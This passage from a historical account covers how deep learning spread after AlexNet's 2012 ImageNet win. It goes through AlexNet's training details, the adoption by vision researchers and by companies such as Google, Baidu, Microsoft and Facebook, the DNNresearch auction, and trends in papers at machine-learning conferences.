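The other danger was overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Each label, chosen from 1,000, supplies about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, far too few to determine 60 million weights. The team enlarged the training set by scaling each image to 256 by 256 pixels and cutting out a 224 by 224 piece at random, sometimes mirrored. The 32 × 32 positions and two orientations give 2,048 versions of each picture. They also shifted the colours slightly. At test time they averaged the network's predictions over ten crops of each image, which lowered the top-5 error on the 2010 images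 from 18.3 to 17.0 percent.

They also used dropout, a technique Hinton's group had just introduced. During training, each unit in the first two fully connected layers had a 50 percent chance of being switched off for each picture. Because a unit could not rely on particular other units, it had to learn something useful in combination with many different ones. At test time all units ran, with their outputs halved to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, and Hinton puts its benefit at about one percentage point.

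The team trained the network on two consumer gaming cards, Nvidia GTX 580s, priced at about $500 each at release. One card's 3 gigabytes of memory could not hold the network, so Krizhevsky put half of the filters on each card, with the cards exchanging results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the images.

### Two winning scores, 15.3 and 16.4 percent

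Accounts of the 2012 contest give AlexNet's top-5 error as either 15.3 or 16.4 percent. Both are correct, because the organisers' results page lists two entries from the Toronto team (ImageNet, 2012). For the 16.4 percent entry, the team averaged the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's images. For the 15.3 percent entry, they added two networks first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of autumn 2011, which had 15 million images in 22,000 categories. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo group using Fisher vectors, had an error of 26.2 percent.

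The 16.4 percent error rate is the fairer one to compare with earlier winners, and the organisers use it that way. It is 37 percent lower than the runner-up's error rate, while the 15.3 percent figure is 42 percent lower. Chance cannot explain the gap. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test images many times and found a 99.9 percent confidence interval of 16.0 to 16.8 percent for the Toronto entry and 25.7 to 26.7 percent for the Tokyo entry.

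A single network had a top-5 error of 18.2 percent, so averaging several networks was not decisive either. The team also measured the gains from some of its other choices. Spreading a larger network over two graphics cards lowered the error by 1.2 points, damping a unit's output when neighbouring filters responded strongly lowered it by 1.2, overlapping the pooling neighbourhoods by 0.3, and averaging ten crops of each image by 1.3. If these gains simply add up, which is a rough assumption, the single network would have had an error of 22.2 percent without them, still four points better than Tokyo's. Most of the lead therefore came from training a large convolutional network on many labelled pictures rather than from these refinements.

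### The expertise that the network replaced

AlexNet received raw pixel values, and its only preprocessing was to resize each picture and subtract the average pixel values. It did not use SIFT, Fisher vectors or a separate classifier. Although nobody had programmed it to look for edges, many of the filters its first layer learned respond to edges at particular angles or to blobs of colour, much like the measurements vision researchers had designed by hand.

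This was harder for specialists to accept than the change in speech recognition, because vision groups' knowledge was mostly about features and their encodings, which were now unnecessary. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most vision researchers had believed a vision system needed to be carefully designed by hand, based on a detailed understanding of the task.

Earlier successes had not changed that belief. When LeCun's networks learned to read digits, Hinton told Mitchell, "all the vision people said, you know, that's not real vision". Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley, writes in an introduction to the reprinted AlexNet paper in Communications of the ACM that the field regarded MNIST and CIFAR as "toy" datasets. MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR is a collection of tiny photographs. Researchers also joked that having "neural networks" in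 a paper's title lowered its chances at the NIPS machine-learning conference.

Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland won four computer-vision competitions on other image collections with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but that these wins had far less effect on the field than the ImageNet result.

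Krizhevsky and colleagues write that in 2012 the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. LeCun complained to the organisers about the reviews. This account comes from LeCun's allies, and the reviewers may have had other objections. The stated reason is also defensible if the aim of the field is to understand vision, because a network can be accurate without researchers knowing why it works. But judging methods by that standard meant rejecting the one that was about to cut the ImageNet error rate by more than a third.

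Hinton adds that once ImageNet appeared, LeCun saw that a neural network could win the contest. LeCun tried to get graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in his laboratory at New York University to enter, but "they all declined". Hinton does not give their reasons. If the story is right, the laboratory passed up the chance even though its leader had invented the method and had no prejudice against it. Entering meant months of programming for an uncertain result, and Toronto had a student who was exceptionally good at that kind of programming.

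### Florence, October 2012

According to the contest page, ImageNet (2012), the contest closed on September 30, 2012, and the organisers sent preliminary results to the entrants on October 8. Four days later Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at a workshop in Florence, in a room where people were standing. According to Understanding AI, LeCun stood up afterwards and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision".

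Malik, who was at the Florence meeting, remembers that everyone was impressed but that people disagreed about how far the result would generalise. They questioned whether the approach would extend from naming the main object in a picture to finding every object in it, and whether other groups could reproduce the result or it was fragile. Some also raised the old worry about local optima. Malik had been a sceptic himself. Some time earlier he had told Hinton that convincing vision researchers would take results on the real-world images they used themselves, and he likes to think that this conversation helped inspire AlexNet. After the meeting, he writes, sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories to investigate these questions, and "within a year or two, the evidence was quite clear".

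Hinton told Mitchell that Malik and Andrew Zisserman, who led the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, had been among his most vigorous opponents, and that both conceded when they saw the results. "That never happens in science," he said. Zisserman's group then took up neural networks and, by Hinton's account, was building better ones than Toronto's after about a year.

The contest scores bear Hinton out. In the table, each entry is a team's best top-5 error in classification, from Russakovsky and colleagues.

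| University group | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 27.0%, hand-designed features | 15.2%, network plus hand-designed features | 7.3%, networks |
| Amsterdam | 29.6%, hand-designed features | 14.3%, networks | 12.1%, networks |
| Tokyo | 26.2%, hand-designed features | 24.4%, hand-designed features | 18.3%, network plus hand-designed features |

Oxford's 2013 entry combined the older Fisher vector method with a convolutional network. Oxford's deeper version of the Fisher vector had an error rate of 23.1 percent on its own. The network, a smaller relative of AlexNet, had an error rate of 17.7 percent, slightly better than a single Toronto network a year earlier. Multiplying the two systems' probabilities reduced the error to 15.2 percent. A year later Oxford had dropped the Fisher vectors. The Tokyo group, the runner-up in 2012, kept using the older methods longest, and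 its error barely changed until it added a network.

No team used a deep network in the 2010 or 2011 ImageNet contests, and only one of the six classification teams did in 2012. In 2013, 16 of the 18 classification teams used convolutional networks, three of them alongside hand-designed features, according to the entry descriptions in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013). The exceptions were the Tokyo group and a two-person team that got 82 percent of the images wrong. In 2014, almost all of the 36 teams used convolutional networks.

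These shares are an imperfect measure because people choose whether to enter. A researcher with a good hand-designed system and no network may have seen little point in entering in 2013. Newcomers could also have raised the share without anyone changing their mind, since 24 teams took part in 2013, more than in the previous three contests combined. The table avoids these problems because it follows three groups that entered with hand-designed features in 2012. All three switched to neural networks, two of them within a year.

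The winning 2012 system was easy to copy. Krizhevsky had published his GPU code, and several 2013 teams built on it or measured their own software against it. The National University of Singapore, which came second, thanked him for sharing it. Most teams that reported a training time needed about a week on a single graphics card. Clarifai, a new company founded by Matthew Zeiler from LeCun's department at New York University, won with an error rate of 11.7 percent after training each network for ten days on one card. LeCun's own group had an error rate of 14.2 percent that year.

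### Berkeley and the reuse of trained networks

At Berkeley, Yangqing Jia, Jeff Donahue and Trevor Darrell rebuilt AlexNet as free software called DeCAF. In the 2013 contest their single network had an error rate of 19.2 percent, about a point worse than Toronto's. They traced the difference to leaving out the colour shifts during training. The result answered the worry that only Toronto could make such a network work. The Berkeley team wrote that it had entered to promote a public, easy-to-use implementation, and it also promised to release the trained network.

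The trained network was the more valuable release, because other researchers could use it without training anything large. They ran a picture through it and kept the 4,096 numbers produced by the second-to-last layer. These numbers served as features for an ordinary support vector machine, which needs only a modest number of labelled examples. A vision group could keep its familiar classifier and its small specialised datasets and replace only the features, much like the partial step that had made adoption easy in speech recognition.

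In 2014 Ali Sharif Razavian and colleagues at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm tested whether features from the New York University network, which had learned only to name objects in ImageNet pictures, would work for other tasks. They fed the features to a simple linear classifier and tried it on tasks increasingly unlike the original one: classifying objects in other collections, recognising scenes, telling apart species of birds and flowers, and detecting attributes such as what a person is wearing. Classifiers using these features beat highly tuned systems in all of these tasks. This mattered for adoption because most vision researchers did not work on ImageNet, and many had datasets too small to train a network from scratch.

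Jia followed DeCAF with Caffe, a faster software package that let researchers define and train their own networks. Oxford's 2014 system and entries from teams in South Korea and the Czech Republic built on Caffe. Jia had moved to Google by then and was on the team that won the 2014 classification contest.

### Finding every object in a picture

Malik's question about finding objects took longer to settle. In the contest's detection task, which began in 2013, a system had to draw a box around every instance of 200 kinds of object. The organisers scored systems by mean average precision. Average precision is higher when a system finds more of the instances of one kind of object and raises fewer false alarms, and the score is the mean over all 200 kinds.

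The Amsterdam team won the 2013 detection task with a score of 22.6 percent, using hand-designed colour features and a neural network only for a final adjustment. New York University's network scored 19.4 percent using extra training data, and Toronto's entry scored 11.5 percent. At the end of 2013, a sceptic could still have argued that neural networks were good at naming the main object in a picture but little else.

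Berkeley's R-CNN, which Ross Girshick, Donahue, Darrell and Malik first described in November 2013, removed that argument. It combined the new features with existing vision techniques:

1. An older method, partly developed at Amsterdam, proposes about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object.
2. The software resizes each region to fit the network's input.
3. A network trained on ImageNet classification, and then trained further on the detection images, computes features for the region.
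4. One support vector machine per category scores the features, and the software discards boxes that overlap a better-scoring one.

R-CNN scored 31.4 percent on the 2013 detection task, compared with Amsterdam's winning 22.6. R-CNN had used the classification images as additional training data, but this explains little of the gap, because Russakovsky and colleagues found that other teams gained only about one to three and a half points by adding those images. At least seven other teams built on R-CNN or cited it in the 2014 contest, where Google had the best score, 43.9 percent. Malik, who helped develop R-CNN, names it as the work that showed AlexNet's design could be adapted to object detection, so his own research had disproved his objection.

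### Oxford's deeper networks

Zisserman and his student Karen Simonyan used the 2014 contest to test the effect of making a network deeper. They kept the design simple, using 3 by 3 filters throughout. Two such layers in a row cover a 5 by 5 area of the picture, and three cover 7 by 7. For a single channel, three 3 by 3 filters have 27 weights, compared with 49 for one 7 by 7 filter, and the stack applies the rectified linear function three times instead of once. Their networks had up to 19 layers with weights, compared with eight in AlexNet.

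One of these networks, with 16 layers, had an error rate of 8.4 percent by itself. Averaging several gave 7.3 percent, second to Google's 6.7. The Oxford group, which had relied on hand-designed features two years earlier, also won the separate task of locating a picture's main object. The winning error rate kept falling, to 3.57 percent in 2015 and 2.25 percent in 2017, the contest's last year, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

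### How long the switch took

Researchers involved in the switch to neural networks give similar accounts of how long it took. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that vision researchers switched "over the next year or two", and Malik says convincing evidence took about as long to accumulate. Hinton told VentureBeat in 2022 that "pretty much all the computer vision research had switched to neural nets" by 2013, whereas in 2007 one conference had considered two deep-learning papers too many.

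Hinton's date fits image classification, where 16 of 18 contest teams had switched to neural networks by the end of 2013, but it is a little early for detection, where hand-designed features still won that year, and for the field's prizes. In June 2013 the best-paper award at CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, went to a Google paper on speeding up an older, hand-designed detector so that it could look for 100,000 kinds of object. Google's researchers had submitted it only weeks after Florence, so the award reflects work done before the news could have had much effect. Google already used neural networks in its speech products but was still doing prominent vision research without them.

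The best estimate is that computer-vision researchers took about one year to adopt deep learning for classification and two for detection, counting from the Florence workshop in October 2012. This describes the groups that competed, which were probably quicker than the rest. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of researchers' careers, reports that adoption was uneven. By comparison, Microsoft and Google needed about two and a half years to get from the 2009 Toronto speech result to a first product. Most university vision researchers had thought neural networks could not compete, yet they made a larger change, adoption across a whole field, in less time.

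## How companies turned the ImageNet result into products, 2012 to 2016

On May 23, 2013, a little over seven months after the Florence workshop, Google launched a photo search that ran on a network much like AlexNet. The research groups at Oxford and Amsterdam had not yet entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest. Google moved this quickly because a group there had spent two years writing software for training very large networks, and because the company then hired the people who had won the contest with AlexNet.

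### What Google had before the contest

In 2011, Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor working part-time at Google, started the group that became known as Google Brain. It began inside X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects. According to X's *Brain*, a short history of the project, the team wanted to see whether it could move neural networks from the laboratory into everyday products much faster. The group moved from X to Google itself in late 2012.

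The networks the group wanted to train were too big for the usual equipment. Graphics cards of the time typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory, and a network that did not fit lost most of the card's speed advantage. Krizhevsky split AlexNet over two cards to get round this. Google had data centres full of ordinary processors, so its engineers wrote DistBelief, a program that trains one network on hundreds or thousands of machines. Dean, Corrado and colleagues presented the system in 2012 in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*.

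DistBelief can split the network itself across machines. Each machine computes the outputs of its own units and sends only the values that units on other machines need. The benefit depends on how densely the units connect. A speech network with 42 million weights, in which every unit connects to the whole layer below, ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one. Adding more machines slowed it down because they spent their time sending messages. An image network with 1.7 billion weights, in which each unit takes input from only a small area, ran 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one.

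DistBelief can also run many copies of the network at once, each on its own share of the training examples. The copies have to work on one common set of weights, which sits on a group of machines known as parameter servers. Each copy repeats a cycle:

1. It fetches the current weights from the parameter servers.
2. It processes a small batch of examples and computes the gradients by backpropagation.
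3. It sends the gradients to the servers, which subtract a small multiple of them from the weights.
4. It starts again without waiting for the other copies.

These updates are asynchronous, so a slow or broken machine delays only its own copy. In a cluster of a thousand machines, at least one is nearly always slow or broken. The drawback is that a copy often computes its gradients from weights that other copies have since changed.

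Suppose the error is w², so the gradient is 2w and the best weight is 0. The weight starts at 1, and each update subtracts a tenth of the gradient. A single copy of the model moves the weight to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51. But if ten copies fetch the weight while it is 1, each sends back a gradient of 2, and the servers subtract 0.2 ten times. The weight ends at −1, where the error is the same as at the start.

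Dean and colleagues reduced this danger with Adagrad, a rule that gives each weight its own step size:

η_K = γ / √(Δw_1² + … + Δw_K²)

Here Δw_1 to Δw_K are the gradients that the weight has received so far, and γ is a constant. The steps shrink as a weight keeps receiving large gradients. With γ = 0.2, the first of the ten outdated gradients moves the weight by 0.2, but the tenth moves it by only 0.06, and the weight ends very close to 0. The team also trained a single copy for about ten hours before starting the others. They conceded that there was little theoretical reason to think the method was safe for deep networks, but it worked well in their tests.

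The cluster trained the speech network to a given accuracy in less than a tenth of the time one graphics card took. The comparison was uneven because the fastest set-up ran 200 copies of the network against a single card, but that might not matter to a company with idle machines. In *Large-Scale Deep Learning for Intelligent Computer Systems*, a set of slides from about the end of 2015, Dean gives a rule of thumb for how waiting affects research. People tolerate waits of one to four days by running many experiments side by side. If a result takes weeks, they try only their best ideas, and if it takes more than a month, they should not start. By the time of the slides, Google needed only a day to train a network that would have taken one card six weeks.

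### The cat experiment

In June 2012 the group became famous for a network that had learned to recognise cats without anyone telling it what a cat was. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, describe how they took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion weights on them for three days, using 1,000 machines. The frames had no labels. Each of the network's three stages learned instead to describe its input in terms of features and then to rebuild the input from that description, by minimising

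Σ_i ( ‖W_2 W_1ᵀ x_i − x_i‖² + λ Σ_j √(ε + H_j (W_1ᵀ x_i)²) )

The weights W_1 turn an input x_i into features, and W_2 turns the features back into a copy of the input, so the first term measures how much the copy differs from the original. In the second term, H_j adds up the squares of a group of neighbouring features, and ε is a tiny constant. This term is small when only a few groups are active, and λ sets how much it counts. Training therefore favours features that can reproduce a picture with only a few groups active.

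The researchers then searched the trained network for single units that responded to particular things. They tested for faces with 37,000 pictures, about a third of them of faces. The best unit classified 81.7 percent correctly, compared with 74 percent for the best of 100,000 simple filters and 64.8 percent for always answering "not a face". When they removed the frames containing faces from the training set, the best unit fell to 72.5 percent, so the network had learned about faces from seeing them. The cat unit classified about 75 percent correctly on a test with the same proportions, about ten points better than always answering "not a cat".

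After the team trained the network further on labelled images from ImageNet's full set of 22,000 categories, its first guess was right 15.8 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for the previous best system. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, a post for the general public, Dean and Ng (2012) hoped that unlabelled pictures from the web could make up for the shortage of labelled ones.

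Parloff (2016), in the Fortune article *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life*, wrote that almost every deep-learning product then on sale had learned from labelled data, whereas Google's cat experiment had used unlabelled images. AlexNet, four months after the cat experiment, had also learned from labelled pictures, using two gaming cards and about a sixteenth as many weights. The part of the cat experiment that Google carried over into its products was DistBelief, the software used to train the network.

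### An auction in a casino hotel

After Florence, large companies began offering to hire Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever, acquire them or fund a company for them. Hinton told Mitchell that the three had no idea what they were worth. Craig Boutilier, a Toronto colleague and expert on auctions, suggested holding one. The three set up DNNresearch, a company with no product, only so that somebody could buy it and hire them.

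The auction took place in December 2012 at a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, where the NIPS conference was meeting. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu (the largest Chinese search company) and DeepMind, a London start-up. Each bid had to be at least $1 million higher than the last. DeepMind dropped out fairly early. The sellers stopped the auction when the price reached $44 million.

Hinton gives several reasons for choosing Dean's group over Baidu. The price was already as much as the sellers could imagine wanting, so the choice of employer began to matter more than another million. Hinton could not fly at the time, so he could not travel to China for Baidu. He had also spent the summer of 2012 in Dean's group and liked the people. Jacobs (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, recalls that Hinton had joined as a "64-year-old intern". The sellers told Baidu they had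 received an offer they could not refuse, meaning the chance to work with Dean.

Baidu was apparently still willing to bid, so the team could have got more than the $44 million Google paid, which came to nearly $15 million a person. Google was paying mostly for three people who could do such work again, along with rights to the technology, because the Toronto group had already published the network's design and anyone could download Krizhevsky's GPU code.

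Google could also let Hinton run models too large for a university. Peter Norvig, a research director there, told MIT Technology Review that the company had attracted Hinton by asking whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

The University of Toronto announced the sale on March 12, 2013, in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google*. The parties did not disclose the price. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton divided his time between the company and the university. According to the university's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, Google had just given Hinton's research group $600,000, and the deal would support the graduate students who stayed behind.

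### Photo search, step by step

Google's image search had ranked pictures on the web mostly by their file names and the words around them, rather than by their visual content. People's own photographs rarely have surrounding text or descriptive file names. In 2011 Google added a search that compared hand-designed features of an uploaded picture with those of billions of others. Jingbin Wang, an engineer on the project, said at the time that it worked well for the Eiffel Tower but badly for things without a fixed shape, such as a crumpled blanket or a puppy.

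*Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) described how Google's team replaced this kind of method. After the contest, the team built networks like Toronto's and trained them on Google's own software. On the company's test set, these networks had twice the average precision of anything else the team had tried. Rosenberg did not give the scores, so it is unclear how precise the networks were in absolute terms. The improvement was enough for Google to acquire the rights to the technology and put its full effort into a product.

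The contest's 1,000 categories included many dog breeds, which people rarely search for in their holiday photos. Rosenberg's team chose about 2,000 classes from the most popular labels on Google+ Photos, keeping those that a person could recognise by eye. Each class was an entry in a database of things rather than a word, so "jaguar" the animal and "jaguar" the car were separate classes. The team collected 5,000 training images per class, compared with roughly 1,000 in the contest, for a total of 10 million, about eight times as many as AlexNet had.

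The training pictures came from the web, where a photograph of a flower tends to be a carefully composed shot of one flower. In a personal photograph, the flower may be in the background behind a person. Rosenberg's team found that the network still worked on personal photographs. It also learned classes whose examples look very different, such as cars seen from inside and outside, and vague classes such as "kiss" and "meal".

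Before launching its photo search in 2013, Google cut the list of image classes from 2,000 to the 1,100 that the network recognised most precisely. This was an easy way to make the product more accurate without improving the model, and contest entrants did not have that option. The remaining mistakes were mostly ones that users forgive, such as labelling a donkey as a dog, whereas older systems might label a tree as a dog. Users can also quickly skip a wrong picture in search results.

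Kulick (2013), in *Finding your photos more easily with Google Search*, announced the photo search feature on May 23 for people signed in to Google+ and searching in English. Rosenberg put the time from academic laboratory to launch at "just a little over six months". Counting from the Florence workshop, it was seven months and eleven days, about a twelfth of the seven-year average that Mansfield found for American industry.

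### Baidu, Microsoft and Facebook

Baidu's first deep-learning product came out of the speech work. In November 2012, a month before the auction, it launched a voice search based on deep networks, which it said cut errors by about 30 percent. In January 2013 it announced an Institute of Deep Learning. Kai Yu, who ran it, had led the NEC laboratory that won the first ImageNet contest with hand-designed features. Baidu hired Ng as its chief scientist in May 2014. By September 2016, according to Parloff, Baidu's customers had tripled their use of its speech products in 18 months.

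Microsoft also extended its speech work before it turned to pictures. Peter Lee, who helped run Microsoft Research, told Parloff that deep learning had entered the company's commercial speech products in 2011, but Microsoft's own announcement of a first such product is from June 2012. In June 2013 the company moved voice search on Windows phones to deep networks, and reported answers in half the time with about 15 percent fewer errors. In December 2014 it released a preview of Skype Translator, which translated spoken conversations between English and Spanish.

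Facebook, which had no such line of products to extend, hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, one of the researchers behind Google's cat experiment. It then hired LeCun to head a new research laboratory, and announced his appointment at the NIPS conference in December 2013. Marginally Interesting (2014), a machine-learning researcher's blog, mentioned that appointment alongside Google's purchase of Hinton's company and a new Amazon laboratory under Ralf Herbrich, who had worked at Microsoft and Facebook.

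Ranzato was soon part of the team behind DeepFace, which Facebook made public in March 2014. Given two photographs, DeepFace estimates whether they show the same person. It first fits a rough three-dimensional model to each face and uses it to turn the face to the front. The eyes and mouth then always fall in the same place, so the network does not need to follow AlexNet in applying the same filter everywhere. Three of its layers learn separate filters for each position, as the network in the cat experiment did. Facebook trained it on 4.4 million labelled photographs of about 4,000 of its users.

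On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard public test made of news photographs, Facebook's DeepFace correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person in 97.35 percent of pairs. The best earlier system had scored 96.33 percent, so DeepFace made 28 percent fewer errors. People score 97.53 percent. A university group could not easily have repeated the work, since only Facebook had the training photographs. The result was impressive as research, but Facebook did not present it as a new feature.

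Buying a start-up or opening a laboratory showed that a company expected something from deep learning, but not much about how widely the company was using it. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, which had dropped out early from the Lake Tahoe auction, for about £400 million. DeepMind had no product, and its best-known result was a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. It first published a saving for Google in July 2016, when it reported that its networks had cut the energy used to cool data centres by up to 40 percent.

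### Products that took years

Even Google was slow to adopt neural networks in some of its speech products. Google Voice, a telephone service, had transcribed its users' voicemail with Gaussian mixture models since 2009, and kept using them for three years after neural networks reached Android phones. Beaufays (2015) explained in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* that by then the old system was so far behind that the team rebuilt it from scratch.

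The new system used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries its state from each step to the next, so earlier sounds can influence how it processes later ones. The network used long short-term memory (LSTM) units, each of which has a memory cell and learns when to write to it, read it and clear it.

A shortage of training data delayed the project. The team had only a small set of voicemails that people were allowed to transcribe by hand, so they asked users to donate more and promised that no human would listen to them. The old system's transcripts had too many mistakes to train on. The team therefore transcribed the messages again with improved acoustic models, trained the language model on the better transcripts, and repeated the process with the new language model. At one point the recogniser began to treat stretches of speech as noise and skip them, and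 each round of retraining on its own output made the problem worse. After the team fixed this, the error rate settled at about half that of the old system.

Google announced automatic answers to email as an April Fool's joke in 2009, then launched them as a real feature, Smart Reply, in its Inbox app on November 5, 2015. A small network decides whether a message is worth a quick answer, and a recurrent network then writes some short ones. Corrado reports in *Lessons in practical machine intelligence* that by February 1, 2016, Smart Reply accounted for more than 10 percent of replies sent from Inbox on phones.

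Companies quoted their gains loosely. Corrado's slides credit neural networks with cutting Google's speech recognition errors by more than 20 percent, while Dean's slides put the cut at more than 30 percent. Both cite the same two Google blog posts, from August 2012 and August 2015.

Translation took the longest of the big language products. Google's old system stored a huge number of phrases with their likely translations and pieced sentences together from them. In September 2014 Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sutskever, who was by then at Google, showed that an LSTM network could convert a French or English sentence into a list of numbers and then produce the translation one word at a time. Researchers in Montreal added attention, which lets the network use the relevant words of the original as it produces each new one.

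Google switched its Chinese-to-English translations to a network of this kind in September 2016. The company's paper, by Yonghui Wu, Mike Schuster and colleagues, reported that it reduced translation errors by 60 percent on average. Nobody had counted errors. People who knew both languages had scored translations of sample sentences from 0 to 6, and the researchers calculated

(new system − old system) / (human translator − old system)

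For Chinese to English, the old system scored 3.69, the network 4.26 and a human translator 4.64, so the network closed 60 percent of the gap (0.57 of 0.95 points). For other language pairs, the figure ranged from 58 to 87 percent. These are large gains, though the test sentences were fairly simple and stood alone. Most readers would also take "60 percent fewer errors" to mean something other than a 60 percent smaller gap in scores.

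Speed was an obstacle for translation, as it had been for speech recognition on phones. Google ran the translation network on tensor processing units, chips it had designed for neural networks. Parloff reports that in May 2016 the company revealed it had been using them for more than a year.

### How many projects

Google had two deep-learning projects in 2012 and more than 1,000 by September 2016, according to a spokesperson cited by Parloff.

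The figure seems to come from a chart that Dean used in talks. The vertical axis in his slides shows the number of directories in Google's code that contain a file describing a neural network, and a list beside it includes Android, Gmail and drug discovery. A version of the chart in the National Academies' *Machine Learning and Growth* (2016) covers 2012 to 2015, and its axis goes up to 1,500.

A directory with a model file in it might hold a product that millions of people use or an intern's experiment that nobody opened again, so the count of such directories is closer to a measure of how many people inside Google were trying the method. In February 2015, Dean gave a more cautious number in *Building More Intelligent Computer Systems with Large-Scale Deep Learning*, saying that "dozens of different groups" at Google had used his team's software.

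Better tools made deep learning easier to try. DistBelief handled large training runs well but was too rigid for researchers who wanted to test unusual designs. Dean's group replaced it with TensorFlow, in which a user describes any calculation as a network of simple operations and the software distributes the work across phones, processors or graphics cards. Google released TensorFlow publicly on November 9, 2015.

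### Advertising and ranking stayed with older methods

The systems that earned most of these companies' money were slower to change. In January 2016 Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at the University of Sheffield, wrote that most machine learning in companies still predated deep learning. His examples were Google's matching of ads to users, Facebook's news feed ranking and Amazon's product recommendations. These relied on well-engineered versions of simple methods such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and logistic regression.

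Logistic regression estimates the chance that a user will click on an advertisement as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_i w_i x_i))

Each x_i is typically 1 or 0 and records one fact, such as whether the search contained the word "shoes" or whether the user is on a phone. If the weights of the facts that apply add up to −3, the predicted chance of a click is about 4.7 percent. The model is a neural network with no middle layers. Even with billions of weights, it needs little computation for each prediction, because only the few facts that apply to a given user enter the sum. Engineers could retrain it every day on fresh clicks, and it could make a prediction within milliseconds.

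Learned features helped so much with images and speech because a single pixel or sound sample means little by itself. A fact such as "searched for shoes" is already informative, so the middle layers of a network had less to discover, and the gains were smaller. In June 2016 Google engineers described a test in the company's app store of a system that combined logistic regression with a deep network. Users installed 3.9 percent more apps than with logistic regression alone, while a deep network by itself gave 2.9 percent more. In an app store with a billion users, a 3.9 percent gain is worth a good deal of money, but it is modest compared with AlexNet's error rate, which was 37 percent lower than its nearest rival's.

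Lawrence's description was right in general but already out of date in places. Baidu's engineers later said they first used deep networks in search advertising in 2013. In February 2015, Dean listed predicting clicks on advertisements among the tasks for which Google groups had trained networks, though they had not necessarily launched those networks. Google added a neural network to web search in 2015 with RankBrain, which uses features of a query and a page to score how well they match. Dean calls it the third most important of hundreds of ranking signals, so ranking still depended heavily on older signals.

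Other ranking systems followed over the next two years:

| System | What it used before | Public evidence of deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product recommendations | Simpler statistical methods | May 2016, when Amazon released the software it used |
| Google's app store | Logistic regression | June 2016 |
| YouTube video recommendations | Matrix factorisation, which gives each user and video a short list of numbers and compares them | September 2016 |
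| Facebook's advertising and news feed | Decision trees and logistic regression | February 2018 |

The table gives publication dates, and a company may have used a system for months before describing it. For Facebook, the gap could be more than a year. Even allowing for these gaps, Google seems to have started using deep learning to rank web results, apps and videos about three to four years after it did so for speech recognition.

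## How fast universities changed: papers, careers and teaching

University researchers adopted deep learning at different speeds in different fields, as companies had in different products. Computer-vision researchers switched within a year or two of AlexNet. Language researchers followed from about 2015, and at the end of that year deep learning was still a minority subject at the general machine-learning conferences. Universities also lost the lead in building the best models, but a field can adopt a method completely and still fall behind companies that use it on a larger scale.

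### A small group at the machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers study learning methods for any kind of data, and their main meetings are ICML and NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018). Around 2010, ICML published a breakdown of 593 submissions by the main subject their authors had chosen. Ten papers came under "Deep Architectures" and eight under "Neural Networks", together 3 percent. Kernel methods, which include support vector machines, had 26.

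ICML accepted seven of the 18 papers, or 39 percent, against about 25 percent of all submissions, which gives little support to neural-network researchers' complaints at the time about hostile reviewers. Eighteen papers are too few to prove much, and some researchers may not have submitted because they expected a rejection. Still, the share seems to have been low mainly because hardly anyone was writing such papers.

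In 2013 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and others founded a deep learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* by Honglin Bao, Beichen Lu and Kai Li (October 2026 version), only 65 of the 5,359 scientists who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in the previous ten years submitted a paper to the first ICLR. Those 65 co-wrote 65.7 percent of the submissions and 77.3 percent of the accepted papers. The conference therefore began with a small group of insiders, and nearly everyone else in the field stayed away at first.

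ICLR stayed small for several years. In 2016 it accepted 80 of 265 submissions, according to conference statistics collected by a research group at MIT, while ICML accepted 322 of 1,327. In 2017 ICLR accepted 198, according to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), a study of conference sizes.

Observers disagreed about how far deep learning had taken over NIPS, one of the older machine-learning conferences, by 2015. The Signal Processing Society's *brief review nips 2015* described the conference as "overtaken by a disproportionate number of papers in deep learning". A blog post from Princeton, *On the spirit of NIPS 2015 and OpenAI* (2015), put the share at only about 10 percent, or roughly 40 of the 403 accepted papers. That was about double the share of convex optimisation, an established subject. The estimate is rough, because the blogger worked mainly on theory and had looked closely at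 only a quarter of the papers. Even if the true share was twice as high, most of the conference's papers were still on other subjects three years after AlexNet.

After 2013, the topics that had set ICLR apart became steadily more common at ICML and NeurIPS. Bao, Lu and Li used a program to pick out the ten most distinctive words in each abstract, and found the 50 topics that ICLR papers favoured most strongly compared with the other two conferences. The gap on those 50 topics nearly closed.

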